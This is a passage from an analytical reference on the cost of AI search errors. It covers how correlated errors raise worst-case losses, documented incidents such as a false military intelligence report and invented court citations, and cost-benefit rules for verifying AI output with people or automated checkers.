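Suppose each person in a group relies on an AI search answer that has a 9% chance of being wrong, and loses $100 if it is. The average total loss is the same whether they all use the same answer or each use a separate one with independent errors. The table compares this average with the loss in a bad case, meaning the smallest amount that would cover the total loss at least 99% of the time.

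| Users | Average loss | Bad case, independent errors | Bad case, one shared answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $90 | $300 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $900 | $1,600 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | $9,000 | $11,200 | $100,000 |

Each additional user of a shared answer adds $9 to the average loss but $100 to the bad case. With independent errors, good and bad luck even out as the number of users grows, so the bad case gets closer to the average. For 1,000 users, it is 24% above the average. With a shared answer, the bad case stays at 11 times the average, however many users there are. An insurer could cover users with independent errors fairly cheaply but would need far larger reserves for users who share an answer.

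Real users fall somewhere in between, since two people who ask the same model the same question may get different answers. If the errors have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the number of wrong answers among N users is

√(N × g × (1 − g) × (1 + (N − 1) × r))

For 100 users and an error rate of 9%, a correlation of 0.1, chosen here as an example, raises the standard deviation from 2.9 wrong answers to 9.4. For 1,000 users, the same correlation raises the standard deviation from 9 to 91, about as large as the average number of wrong answers. Weak correlation therefore matters more as the number of users grows.

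Yu and colleagues provide the best measured evidence on shared errors. The errors they planted did far more harm when every agent that read the shared input received them than when only one did. A more accurate model was not necessarily safer. The largest of their three models, Qwen3.5-122B, was the most accurate in every workflow when no errors were planted, but its accuracy fell by 21 to 33 percentage points when the agents shared an error.

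The damage also depended on the structure of the workflow. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a workflow where the agents exchanged messages freely, but only from 34% to 28% in one where they revised work after feedback.

Shared errors may do much more damage than single errors partly because agents can outvote or correct one agent that is wrong, but not when they have all read the same false statement. A checker that uses the same model or source can fail in the same way. A shared error also reaches more agents, which would increase the damage even if they never corrected each other. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

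Yu and colleagues studied agents within a single workflow. When separate firms use the same AI search system, the total damage in a bad case can be larger because their losses add up. How much larger depends on how often the system gives them the same wrong answer and how many of them act on it before someone notices.

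## What have propagated AI errors cost in practice?

In the spring of 2026, a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo brought the US military close to boarding a Chinese vessel. The unusually detailed public record shows the error becoming more dangerous at each handoff until somebody caught it. Records of most other incidents cover only one or two handoffs, and hardly any include an estimate of the total loss.

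### A false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported for CNN in September that a false intelligence report had circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the vessel.

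In CNN's account, as summarized in Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The system combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to rewrite the result in the usual format of an intelligence report and circulated it within the military. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

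The last column of the table is inference, except in the bottom row.

| Handoff | What passed on | Who could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to analyst | A wrong identification of the cargo | The analyst, by going back to the intelligence about the manifest |
| Analyst to the rest of the military | The same claim in a standard report | A second analyst, before the report went out |
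| Report to planners | A reason to intercept the ship | The planners, by asking how the analyst had identified the cargo |
| Planners to boarding party | An operation about to begin | Officials, who looked into the report and found the error |

By the last handoff, armed personnel were preparing to board and military planes were in the air. CNN, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), reported that the discovery came "just before the planned operation".

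The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. People might have doubted a chatbot's answer, but they were used to trusting documents in this format, so any uncertainty about the cargo could easily be lost when the document was passed on. There is also no single standard for verifying AI output, according to Schuler, who notes that different parts of the military and the intelligence community use different AI systems and safety procedures.

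The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* wrongly states that the analyst in the incident discovered AI had generated the report. According to CNN, officials discovered this when they examined the analyst's work. The difference matters to anyone deciding who should check AI output, because the analyst who introduced the error did not catch it.

The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and nobody has published the cost of the preparations. Even a precise figure would understate the expected loss from this kind of error, because the operation stopped in time. Suppose, for illustration, that the preparations cost $1 million, that boarding the ship would have caused an average loss of $1 billion, and that officials catch such errors in time 95% of the time. The expected loss is then $51 million, but the recorded cost of this incident would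 be $1 million.

CNN's story relies on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second remark is an untestable judgement about what China would have done.

### Invented cases in court

Courts have produced the largest collection of documented AI errors. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions in which a party relied on material that AI had made up, usually citations of cases that do not exist. The list had 149 cases in June 2025 (eDiscovery Today, 2025), 979 on 1 March 2026 (Haber, *The Invisible Ripple Effect*), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States (Vaquill, an AI vendor, 12 October 2026).

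That is an average of more than five new cases a day since March, compared with 39 in the whole of May 2025. Some of the growth must come from wider use of AI, but judges and lawyers also now know to look for invented cases, and Charlotin can add old decisions to *AI Hallucination Cases* when somebody points them out. The list can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it doesn't track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings.

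In the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca (2023), the error did not spread beyond the court filings. A lawyer for a man suing an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited several court decisions it had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them, and the judge fined the two lawyers responsible and their firm a total of $5,000.

Invented cases got further in Shahid v. Esaam, a divorce case in the US state of Georgia, where a trial court relied on two of them in an order. The wife had asked the court to reopen the divorce, arguing that she had not received proper notice of it, and the order denied her request. Her husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign, which is common practice in American courts. The wife appealed and pointed out that the cases did not exist. In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and sent the matter back to the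 trial court. The appeal judges suspected that AI had invented the cases but did not establish this.

Before the judge signed the order, anyone could have caught the error in a few minutes by looking up two citations. Afterwards, correcting it took an appeal, which required work by lawyers and a panel of judges and made the wife wait for a proper decision. The Court of Appeals also fined the husband's lawyer $2,500 for a request for legal fees that relied on another false citation, but fines punish conduct, so they are a poor measure of the harm an error caused.

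The damage multiplier, M, is hard to calculate even for a case as well documented as this, because it depends heavily on the local loss, which nobody had a reason to record. Suppose the appeal cost everyone involved $10,000 in total. If the local loss was $50 of a lawyer's time, M would be 201. If it was $500, M would be 21.

AI errors can also enter a court order through the judge's own staff. In July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order that temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. The order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. Wingate replaced it after lawyers for the state asked about the errors. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley that October, he said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help draft the order, and that the draft had gone out without the usual review.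 The order had legal force, so an error in it could affect everyone subject to the law.

Invented cases might spread further through legal databases. When a judge names a fake case to reject it, the name becomes part of a real court opinion, where later searches can find it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) examines how the databases represent these cases. A lawyer who opens the opinion should see that the case is fake, but a lawyer or program that copies only the citation may miss this.

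Specialist research tools reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library, Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve documents before they answer. Those systems are several generations old, so current rates may well be lower.

### Reports and articles that others reused

The consultancy KPMG withdrew a report on how businesses use AI after the research group GPTZero found numerous AI-generated errors and false claims in the report's case studies, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). The withdrawal doesn't show whether any readers had already relied on the case studies. The same article raises a concern about the Pentagon's own reports, which Congress uses to oversee military spending, because it is unclear how the Pentagon checks the ones that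 AI helps to write.

In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. The contract was for a report to the Australian government on the system of penalties for people on welfare. A university researcher had found that the report cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The government department said the corrections did not affect the report's recommendations. If so, the false references did little damage in later steps, because nothing important depended on them. The repayment was a settlement between a client and a supplier and doesn't measure the loss.

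Other publishers sometimes reuse AI errors. In January 2023, the news site CNET corrected a series of AI-written articles on personal finance. According to one of them, $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in the first year. The correct figure is $300. Haber notes that Bankrate, a finance site with the same owner, also carried the faulty articles. Republishing them gave the errors more readers, but it doesn't show that anyone relied on them. Any financial harm would come from readers basing decisions on the numbers, and nobody knows how many did.

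Haber argues that cases like these are part of a larger process in which AI errors enter professional networks, gain legitimacy each time somebody reuses them, and eventually become impossible to tell apart from real knowledge. This could happen, but most of the examples in the article's introduction show something more limited. In May 2025, the White House published a health report with fabricated sources and then issued a revised version. The journal *PLOS ONE* retracted a paper after finding 18 references it could not verify. Both cases are good evidence that false references can get past review, but they don't show that later work relied on those references.

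A meaningless scientific term provides better evidence of reuse. In a 2025 article for *The Conversation*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s. Scanning software had read across two columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron microscopy". The phrase later appeared in Iranian papers, probably in part because of a translation error, since the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" look almost the same. Language models then learned it from their training data and could suggest it to new authors. The phrase had appeared in 22 papers by the time of the article.

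This error passed through many handoffs over about seventy years, but it may not have done much damage. A reader who knows the subject will recognise that the term should be "scanning electron microscopy", and a paper's conclusions rarely depend on the name of the method. The number of places an error reaches is therefore a poor guide to its M.

### Whether late repairs cost 100 times more

Software engineering has a much older version of the damage multiplier. Many textbooks and consultants have taught that a defect costs 10 to 100 times more to fix late in a project than early. The claim comes mainly from Barry Boehm, who collected data from large projects at companies such as IBM, GTE and TRW in the 1970s and popularised the results in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981).

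The reasoning is similar to that behind M. If someone notices a wrong requirement while it is still a sentence in a document, they can rewrite the sentence. Once developers have built on it, they may have to change the design, the code and the tests, then send a new version to every customer.

In a 2001 article, Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is often 100 times as expensive as fixing it during requirements and design, but that the ratio is closer to 5 for small, non-critical systems. People who repeated the larger number tended to leave out this qualification.

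*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols, Shull and Layman, 2016) tested the claim that issues take more effort to fix the longer they are left, using records from 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014. Fixing issues in later phases did not take consistently or substantially more effort than fixing them soon after they arose. The paper concluded that the effect might be a historical relic that now appears only in certain kinds of projects.

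The result is a strong reason not to assume a ratio of 100, though it doesn't prove that delay is harmless. The teams followed the Team Software Process, a method in which engineers record their time and review their work early, so less careful projects might have had more trouble with late fixes. Boehm's data came from an era when changing and redistributing software was much harder, so both results could be right for their time.

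Neither study measured M, because both measured the effort to repair an error, which excludes the harm the error did before anyone repaired it. If a company hires 20 people because of a wrong market figure, correcting the figure in the spreadsheet takes a minute both before and after the hiring, but the loss is larger afterward. Conversely, a programmer might spend weeks removing a defect from a finished product even though no customer had ever noticed the defect.

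### The Total Cost of AI Error

In a 2026 framework, Anil Prakash Singh tries to put a price on AI errors directly. Singh proposes that costs companies don't measure, called the Total Cost of AI Error, explain why companies report that AI saves time on individual tasks, yet their profit margins show little improvement. The table compares the three components of this total with this reference's formula for expected loss, g × L0 × M.

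| Component | What it includes | Relation to g × L0 × M |
|---|---|---|
| Verification Tax | Labour that moves from production to checking | Outside it, because this is the cost of preventing losses |
| Containment Cost | Detecting, isolating and repairing incidents | Partly inside it, if the incident began with a wrong output |
| Liability Premium | Expected regulatory and reputational exposure | Partly inside it, for the same reason |

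The framework's worked example is a mid-size US bank holding company, a company that owns one or more banks. Under the central assumptions, the total cost of errors and checking exceeds 35% of the labour savings from AI. With the worst-case weighting of scenarios, it exceeds 100%.

Singh calculates these percentages from assumptions, using published studies to set a range for each component and assigning weights to several scenarios. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeats the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs to test how sensitive the result is to them. This can show which assumptions matter most, but it can't correct wrong ones.

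*The Containment Cost* depends heavily on one study of real losses. In *AI and Operational Losses*, McLemore and Mihov (2025) combined confidential data that large US banks report to their supervisors with data on how many of each bank's employees had AI skills. Operational losses are losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. In *Does AI Cause Higher Operational Losses at Banks?*, a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Mihov and McLemore (2025) estimate that a 10% increase in a bank's AI investment raises its quarterly operational losses by 4%. The effect was larger at banks with weak risk management.

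This evidence is valuable because the losses are real and banks had to report them whether or not they became news. But the study measures AI by counting employees with AI skills, and it doesn't identify which losses began with a wrong AI output. Problems with clients, system failures and external fraud were among the main sources of the extra losses. A criminal who exploits a bank's new software causes an operational loss even if all the software's outputs are correct. Banks that hire many AI specialists may also differ from other banks in ways that are hard to control for.

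A bank could measure each of the three components. The cost of verification is easy to overlook because it takes the form of ordinary working time. The total can't be converted into M because it doesn't separate the loss at the original step from losses at later steps. Two banks could each lose 35% of their savings, one through thousands of small mistakes that didn't affect later steps and the other through a handful that did.

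### Why incidents cannot give an average multiplier

Few AI incidents have a reliable figure for total loss, so it is difficult to estimate the average ratio of total loss to local loss. In *Mapping the unknown*, an article from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, Alfi and Cone (2026) write that nobody knows the full financial impact of AI incidents because no consistent system tracks them. Insurers have the same problem. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) describes financial institutions trying to set terms for AI liability without historical data on losses.

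Better accounting wouldn't solve the problem, because the incidents that become public are not a random sample. A wrong figure that nearly starts a war gets into the news, but an analyst who notices a wrong figure and corrects it has no reason to tell anyone. The following table uses invented numbers to show how much difference this could make for 1,000 wrong answers, each with a local loss of $100.

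| What happened to the wrong answer | Number | Total loss from each | Share that became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone caught it at its own step | 900 | $100 | 0% |
| It affected a few later steps | 90 | $1,000 | 10% |
| It affected a major decision | 10 | $50,000 | 100% |

The 1,000 wrong answers cost $680,000, an average of $680 each, so the true M is 6.8. The public record contains only 19 of them, with an average loss of about $26,800. Calculating M from those 19 gives 268, about 39 times too high. Collecting more incidents in the same way would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not correct this bias.

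The bias can also go the other way, because some of the most expensive errors may never come to light. If ten more wrong answers had each led to a $50,000 loss that nobody traced back to AI, the true M would be 11.7, but the public record would be the same. A company that hired too many people because of an AI error might blame the economy. Some losses fall on customers or the public, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes that competing firms do not bear the full cost of the risks they leave unverified. Firms have less reason to investigate losses that fall on others.

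The contents of incident databases depend on who notices errors and who reports them. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents reported to the AI Incident Database between May and November 2025. Misuse accounted for 61% of them and unreliable outputs for 27%. Few involved bias or drift (a model's performance worsening as conditions change). The paper suggests that these are often internal failures that organisations don't disclose. A wrong AI search answer in a company's planning spreadsheet is also an internal failure, so the 27% figure is a poor measure of how common such errors are.

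Court cases are prominent in the record of AI errors partly because courts are unusually good at exposing false citations. The opposing side benefits from finding one, the cited case either exists or doesn't, and the judge often describes the problem in a public decision. Most business reports have no opponent looking for errors in them. So invented citations could be a small share of the AI errors that spread, even though they are the easiest to count.

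To estimate an average M, a firm would have to sample AI outputs at random before knowing what became of them, identify the wrong ones, and follow each through every later use. The sample would have to include errors that someone caught within a minute. It would also have to be large, because rare errors can account for most of the loss. In the invented example, 1% of the wrong answers caused 74% of the total, and a random sample of 100 wrong answers would contain none of those costly answers more than a third of the time.

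## When is a check worth its cost?

A rough estimate of the damage multiplier, M, is often enough for a firm to decide whether to check an AI answer, because the firm only needs to know whether M is above the point where the check saves more than it costs.

### The break-even rule

Suppose someone checks an answer before anyone uses it. The answer is wrong with probability g, the check catches a share c of wrong answers, and each wrong answer would otherwise cause a total loss of L0 × M. The check therefore prevents an expected loss of g × c × L0 × M.

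The firm pays for the check itself and also for its false alarms. Let f be the share of correct answers that the check rejects, and F the cost of each such rejection, such as the time spent on a second search. The check is worth its cost if

price + (1 − g) × f × F < g × c × L0 × M

In the running example, with a 75% catch rate and no false alarms, the check is worth up to $151 if the answer feeds all 30 later uses, and up to $6.75 if nothing depends on it (M = 1). The table adds false alarms at an illustrative cost of $40 each.

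| Correct answers rejected | Cost of false alarms per answer | Most the check is worth with no later uses | Most it is worth with 30 later uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $6.75 | $151 |
| 5% | $1.82 | $4.93 | $149 |
| 15% | $5.46 | $1.29 | $146 |
| 41% | $14.92 | Less than nothing | $136 |

A check that rejects 41% of correct answers would lose money even if it were free when an answer has no later uses, but the same check is well worth its price when the answer has 30. This is because a false alarm costs $40 regardless of the number of later uses, while a missed error costs more with each one.

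The rule also gives the smallest M that justifies a check. At an illustrative wage of $60 an hour, the earlier example's 16-minute check of eight sources costs $16. A 5% false alarm rate raises the full cost to $17.82, and dividing that by $6.75 gives an M of 2.6. With a fan-out of 2 and four handoffs, M reaches 2.6 at a dependence of about 0.34. So the firm only needs to find out whether its dependence is well above a third, not whether it is 0.8 or 0.9.

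The $151 is somewhat too high. Replacing the wrong answers that the check catches, at $40 each, costs another $2.70 per answer checked. And if the local loss has already happened when the check is made, the check can prevent only the later losses, or $144.

A larger problem is that the errors a check catches may be less harmful than average, because they may be obvious enough that the analyst who receives the answer would probably spot them too. If those errors have an average M of 5 instead of 22.4, the check is worth about $34. A firm should therefore estimate the damage from the errors the check would catch instead of using the average for all errors.

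### Choosing between a cheap check and a dearer one

Anand and Singh give a rule for a firm that can choose between two checks. The dearer one is the better choice if

extra price ≤ λ × (1 − g) × m × extra catch rate

Here λ is the loss from a wrong output and m is the chance that a step's input is wrong. The factor 1 − g appears because their check works on a step's input, and catching a bad input doesn't help if the step then makes its own mistake. For a check on the AI search answer itself, the extra price must instead be below g × L0 × M times the extra catch rate.

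Suppose a program costs $2 per answer and catches 50% of errors, while a person costs $30 and catches 90%. The person's extra catches are worth $3.60 × M and cost an extra $28, so the person is the better choice only if M is above 7.8. A firm that compared the person only with no check at all would pay for the person once M passed 3.7, and would overspend whenever M was between 3.7 and 7.8.

Cheap checks can also stop working without anyone noticing. In Anand and Singh's model, an automated test is good value while the tool behind it works properly, but it catches fewer errors when the tool degrades. If the $2 program's catch rate fell to 10% in the degraded state, and M were 5, the firm should switch to the person once it thought the program was more than about 56% likely to be degraded. If M were 2, the person's $30 check would cost more than it saved, so the firm should never switch to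 it, and should use no check if the program had definitely degraded. In their simulations, switching between checks saved nothing when the warning signal carried no information.

A firm faces a similar choice when it can test an output against a written rule with either an AI judge or an ordinary program. The program costs almost nothing to run, but some rules only look as if a program could test them. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) compares the money saved on the AI judge with the expected loss from rules wrongly given to a program. It reports an error rate of 0.11 for Claude Sonnet when it sorted regulatory text. At that rate, replacing a judge that costs 5 cents per test saves money only if a missed violation costs less than about 45 cents.

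Firms can also combine cheap checks with stronger ones. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies a policy that uses a cheap check's score to accept an answer, reject it or send it to a stronger check. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) studies a method that chooses among several checkers and learns which one suits each answer by occasionally consulting an expensive checker that is always right. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that if the budget is fixed and every check costs the same, the best policy starts with the cases where a check removes the most expected error. A firm whose answers differ in importance would rank them by expected loss instead.

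### What a second check adds

A check that misses a quarter of errors can still be useful if the firm repeats it. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives how much each repetition helps. In its model, an AI system produces an answer, one or more checks examine it, and the system starts again unless every check accepts the answer.

The result is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that an answer is wrong divided by the chance that it is right. Each independent check multiplies the odds of an accepted error by

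chance of accepting a wrong answer / chance of accepting a right answer

If a check catches 75% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, the ratio of its acceptance rate for wrong answers to its acceptance rate for right ones is 0.25 / 0.95, or about 0.26. Each check multiplies the odds of error by this ratio. An error rate of 9% corresponds to odds of 0.099. One check reduces the odds to 0.026, so 2.5% of accepted answers are wrong, and a second check with the same ratio reduces that share to 0.7%. If a check accepted wrong answers as readily as right ones, the ratio would be 1 and the share of wrong answers among those accepted would not change, however many answers the check rejected.

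Each added check also rejects more correct answers, so the system has to search more often. The table includes those retries and uses the running example's loss of $2,237 per wrong answer.

| Checks required | Accepted answers that are wrong | Searches per accepted answer | Checks per accepted answer | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.00 | 0 | $201 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.13 | 1.13 | $57 |
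| 2 | 0.7% | 1.21 | 2.42 | $15 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 1.28 | 3.84 | $4 |

At $16 per check, ignoring the small cost of the searches, the first check costs $18 and saves about $145. The second costs another $21 and saves $42. The third costs another $23 and saves only $11, so the firm should stop at two. If nothing depended on the answer, even the first check would save less than $7.

An AI check costs less than a person's time, but it can cost nearly as much as the work it checks. Zhao and colleagues measured a yes-or-no check by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on steps of a long calculation. The check used 87% as many tokens as producing the step, probably because the model had to redo most of the calculation to answer. At that price, and with the acceptance rates above, an accepted answer costs 2.1 times as much as an unchecked one if one check is required, and 3.3 times as much if two are.

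They also tested GPT-6 Astra on 70 chains of 16 maths problems, where each problem used the answer to the one before. It got all 70 final answers right when it worked step by step and a check accepted or rejected each step, compared with 65 when it solved each chain in a single call. The checked version used about 2.5 times as much input. Some of the improvement may have come from working in steps rather than from the check.

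The odds formula assumes that checks are independent of each other and that repeated attempts are too. Checks aren't independent if they tend to miss the same errors, and attempts often aren't independent in AI search. If an answer is wrong because the top-ranked web page is wrong, the next search will probably find the same page. Even in the calculation task, error rates varied sharply between steps, and a retry is least likely to help on the hard steps, where errors are most common.

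### When errors are rare

False alarms become a bigger problem as AI systems improve, because a checker has fewer wrong outputs to find and more correct ones to reject by mistake. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) measured this in *HALLMARK* for programs and models that look for invented citations, using 2,526 bibliography entries. Some entries were genuine, and the others each had one of 14 kinds of fault, such as an invented paper or a real paper with the wrong authors.

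In Kim and colleagues' main test set, 54% of the entries were false. That is far more than in real submissions to scientific conferences, for which they take 2% as a realistic rate. The table applies their measured rates to 1,000 citations, 20 of them false. The first checker only tests whether a paper's digital identifier (DOI) exists.

| Checker | False citations caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct | Cost of running it |
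|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 4 | 42 | 9% | About $0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% | $3.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 | 11% | $5.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 4% | $1.55 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19 | 468 | 4% | $5.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% | $0.25 |

Opus 4.7 catches about 90% of the false citations, but it raises roughly eight false alarms for every correct flag. Only 2% of the citations are false. If 9% were, more than a third of its flags would be correct.

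The price of the model hardly matters, because a person has to review every flag. If each review takes five minutes and costs $5, reviewing Opus 4.7's flags would cost about $845. DeepSeek-V3.2 costs a twentieth as much to run, but reviewing its flags would cost about $3,500.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would cost about $290, but it misses half of the false citations. Opus 4.7 catches about nine more and costs about $550 more, including review, or $64 per extra catch. By Anand and Singh's rule for comparing checks, Opus 4.7 is the better choice if missing a false citation costs more than $64. It almost certainly does in a lawyer's court filing, but probably doesn't in a footnote to an internal memo.

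Letting GPT-5.1 search databases helped it catch more errors but raised its false alarm rate from 41% to 48%. No database contains every paper, and the model tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of it. To isolate the effect, Kim and colleagues applied different rules to the same searches of three databases. Flagging a citation if any database lacked it gave a false alarm rate of 73%. Flagging it only if all three lacked it cut that rate to 5%, but the catch rate fell from 84% to 25% because many false citations contain the title of a real paper.

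Combining two checkers gave the best results. A rule-based program settled 882 of the 1,119 entries in the main test set and sent the other 237 to a language model that could search for more evidence. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second checker, the pair caught 99% of false citations and had a false alarm rate of 3.7%. If 2% of citations were false, about a third of the pair's flags would be correct. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they treat these figures as an upper limit on performance.

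A firm can't simply copy rates from a published table. Opus 4.7's false alarm rate was 7% when Kim and colleagues tested it in May 2026 and 15% when they tested it again in September, and rewording the prompt changed some models' rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. Newer models may do better, but if only 2% of citations were false, even a checker that caught all of them and had a 2% false alarm rate would be wrong about half the time it flagged a citation.

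These checkers also check only whether a citation describes a real paper correctly. They would miss the more common fault found in the OpenBioRQ audit, which was citing a real paper that did not support the claim.

### Whether confirming is cheaper than finding

A check can be well worth doing when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. A crossword solver, for example, may spend ten minutes finding a word and a few seconds testing whether it fits. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, measured whether AI search works the same way.

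Researchers gave search agents questions from several test sets and counted how many times each agent used its search tool. They then gave the same models a proposed answer and told them to search for evidence that it was correct. The test sets included BrowseComp, whose questions require long searches, and GAIA, whose questions are more varied and usually take fewer steps.

| Model | BrowseComp, finding | BrowseComp, confirming | GAIA, finding | GAIA, confirming |
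|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| K2 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

On BrowseComp, confirming an answer took between a quarter and two fifths as many searches as finding it. The difference was much smaller on GAIA, where K2 needed almost as many searches to confirm an answer as to find one.

On BrowseComp, checking also improved accuracy more than extra searching did, and with fewer tool calls. When GLM-4.5 made eight attempts at each question and took the most common answer, it was right 35.7% of the time. Increasing the number of attempts to 32 took about 560 more tool calls and raised accuracy to 40.8%. Checking the original eight attempts took only about 100 more calls and raised accuracy to 45%. Zeng and colleagues used 100 questions, so the exact accuracies are uncertain, but they found a similar pattern with K2.

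BrowseComp answers are especially easy to check because each question lists conditions that the answer must meet. One question asks for a 1992 video game from a series whose first game appeared in a record book and whose fifth was the first with a Chinese dub, among other conditions. Finding the game could take dozens of searches, but once someone has a candidate, they can test it against the conditions one by one.

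A question about the size of a market has no such list. The checker has to find another estimate and decide whether the two measure the same thing, which is much the same work as answering the question. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar variation in scientific problems. Some models could recognise valid DNA sequences that they almost never produced themselves. But with networks of electrical resistors, they had to reconstruct the solution to check it, and often made mistakes in the process.

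How a model checks an answer matters, as does how long it spends checking. In *FINEVERIFY*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) split each question into conditions and had a model look for evidence on each one. The model marked each condition as supported, contradicted or not found, and the method chose the candidate answer with the largest share of supported conditions.

Across four test sets, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 59.2% with one attempt to 67.4% with four attempts and FineVerify choosing between them. Choosing the attempt in which the model reported the most confidence gave 65.8%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the detailed checks. When at least one of the four answers was right, FineVerify selected a right one 90.7% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a check that gave each answer a single overall score. FineVerify also cost less than that check, because it stopped as soon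 as an answer met every condition and reused earlier results for repeated answers.

Treating "not found" as "supported" reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy on one test set from 60.5% to 50.5%. In the citation tests, treating a missing record as proof of an error caused most of the false alarms. FineVerify can avoid this second problem because it compares several candidates, so it can prefer one with more evidence without declaring the others false. A checker with a single answer needs an option besides accepting or rejecting it, such as passing it to a person.

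### Why people and firms check too little

The break-even rule counts every loss, whoever suffers it. But a worker deciding whether to check an answer will give more weight to their own time and to what happens to them if the answer is wrong. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this decision.

In one model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the system and accept the result unchecked. Checking is worthwhile for the worker if the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance of noticing, times the worker's gain from fixing the mistake, is greater than the effort of checking. The institution uses the same calculation, but it has more to lose from a mistake and bears only part of the worker's effort.

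Suppose a worker who is poor at spotting AI mistakes gets a task right 75% of the time by hand, using 1 unit of effort. In the paper's illustrative figures, success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution, which also bears 30% of the cost of effort. If the AI is right 65% of the time, a worker who used it unchecked would lose 1.4 units from the lower success rate and save 1 unit of effort, so the worker does the task by hand.

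If the AI improves to 70%, the loss from lower success falls to 0.7 units, so the worker gives it the whole task and doesn't check the result. The institution loses 1.3 units because the success rate has fallen from 75% to 70%, and gains back only 0.3 from the saved effort. The better AI has made the institution worse off, even though the worker knows exactly how accurate it is. The switch is also sudden. In the basic model, the worker never gives the AI half of the work, so a small improvement in the AI can take a worker from doing all of the work to doing none.

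Huang and colleagues illustrate how to fit the model to real data with one clinician who read 38 sets of chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician was right on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician was right on all of them in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone was right in 14. From these figures they estimate that the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors, but that estimate depends on a difference of one case, and this is far too little data to test the model.

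One remedy is to reward workers for checking the AI's output, which in the model leads more of them to do it. But the institution has to be able to see the checking, and what it can see may be a poor guide to quality. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, visiting more websites didn't predict better answers, so a firm that paid employees for every source they opened might get them to open more sources without reducing errors.

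Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that firms get the savings from leaving AI work unchecked immediately, while much of the damage arrives later or falls on other people. Skipping checks can therefore be profitable for a firm even when it is bad for society.

In the running example, if all 30 later uses are inside the firm, the firm bears the whole loss and will pay $17.82 for a check worth $151. If all 30 are at other companies, the firm bears only the local loss, so the check saves it just $6.75. The firm will then skip the check unless it also bears some of the outside loss.

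Liability and reputation can shift part of that loss back to the firm, and the check becomes profitable once the firm bears about 8% of the losses at other companies. That would happen if one in 13 of them traced the error and recovered its full loss from the firm, or if the firm lost an equivalent amount of future business. If the check cost $100 instead of $16, the firm would have to bear about 66%. So Catalini and colleagues' argument is weakest for cheap checks on widely used answers and strongest for expensive checks.

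Whether firms bear even 8% depends mostly on whether anyone can trace the error. Deloitte and KPMG had to answer for their reports because outsiders could check the contents and knew who had published them. If a wrong market figure reaches another company's forecast through two reports, people may never trace it back to the firm that supplied it. Liability also can't exceed what a firm can pay. A firm with $10 million in assets that causes a $1 billion loss can pay at most 1% of it.

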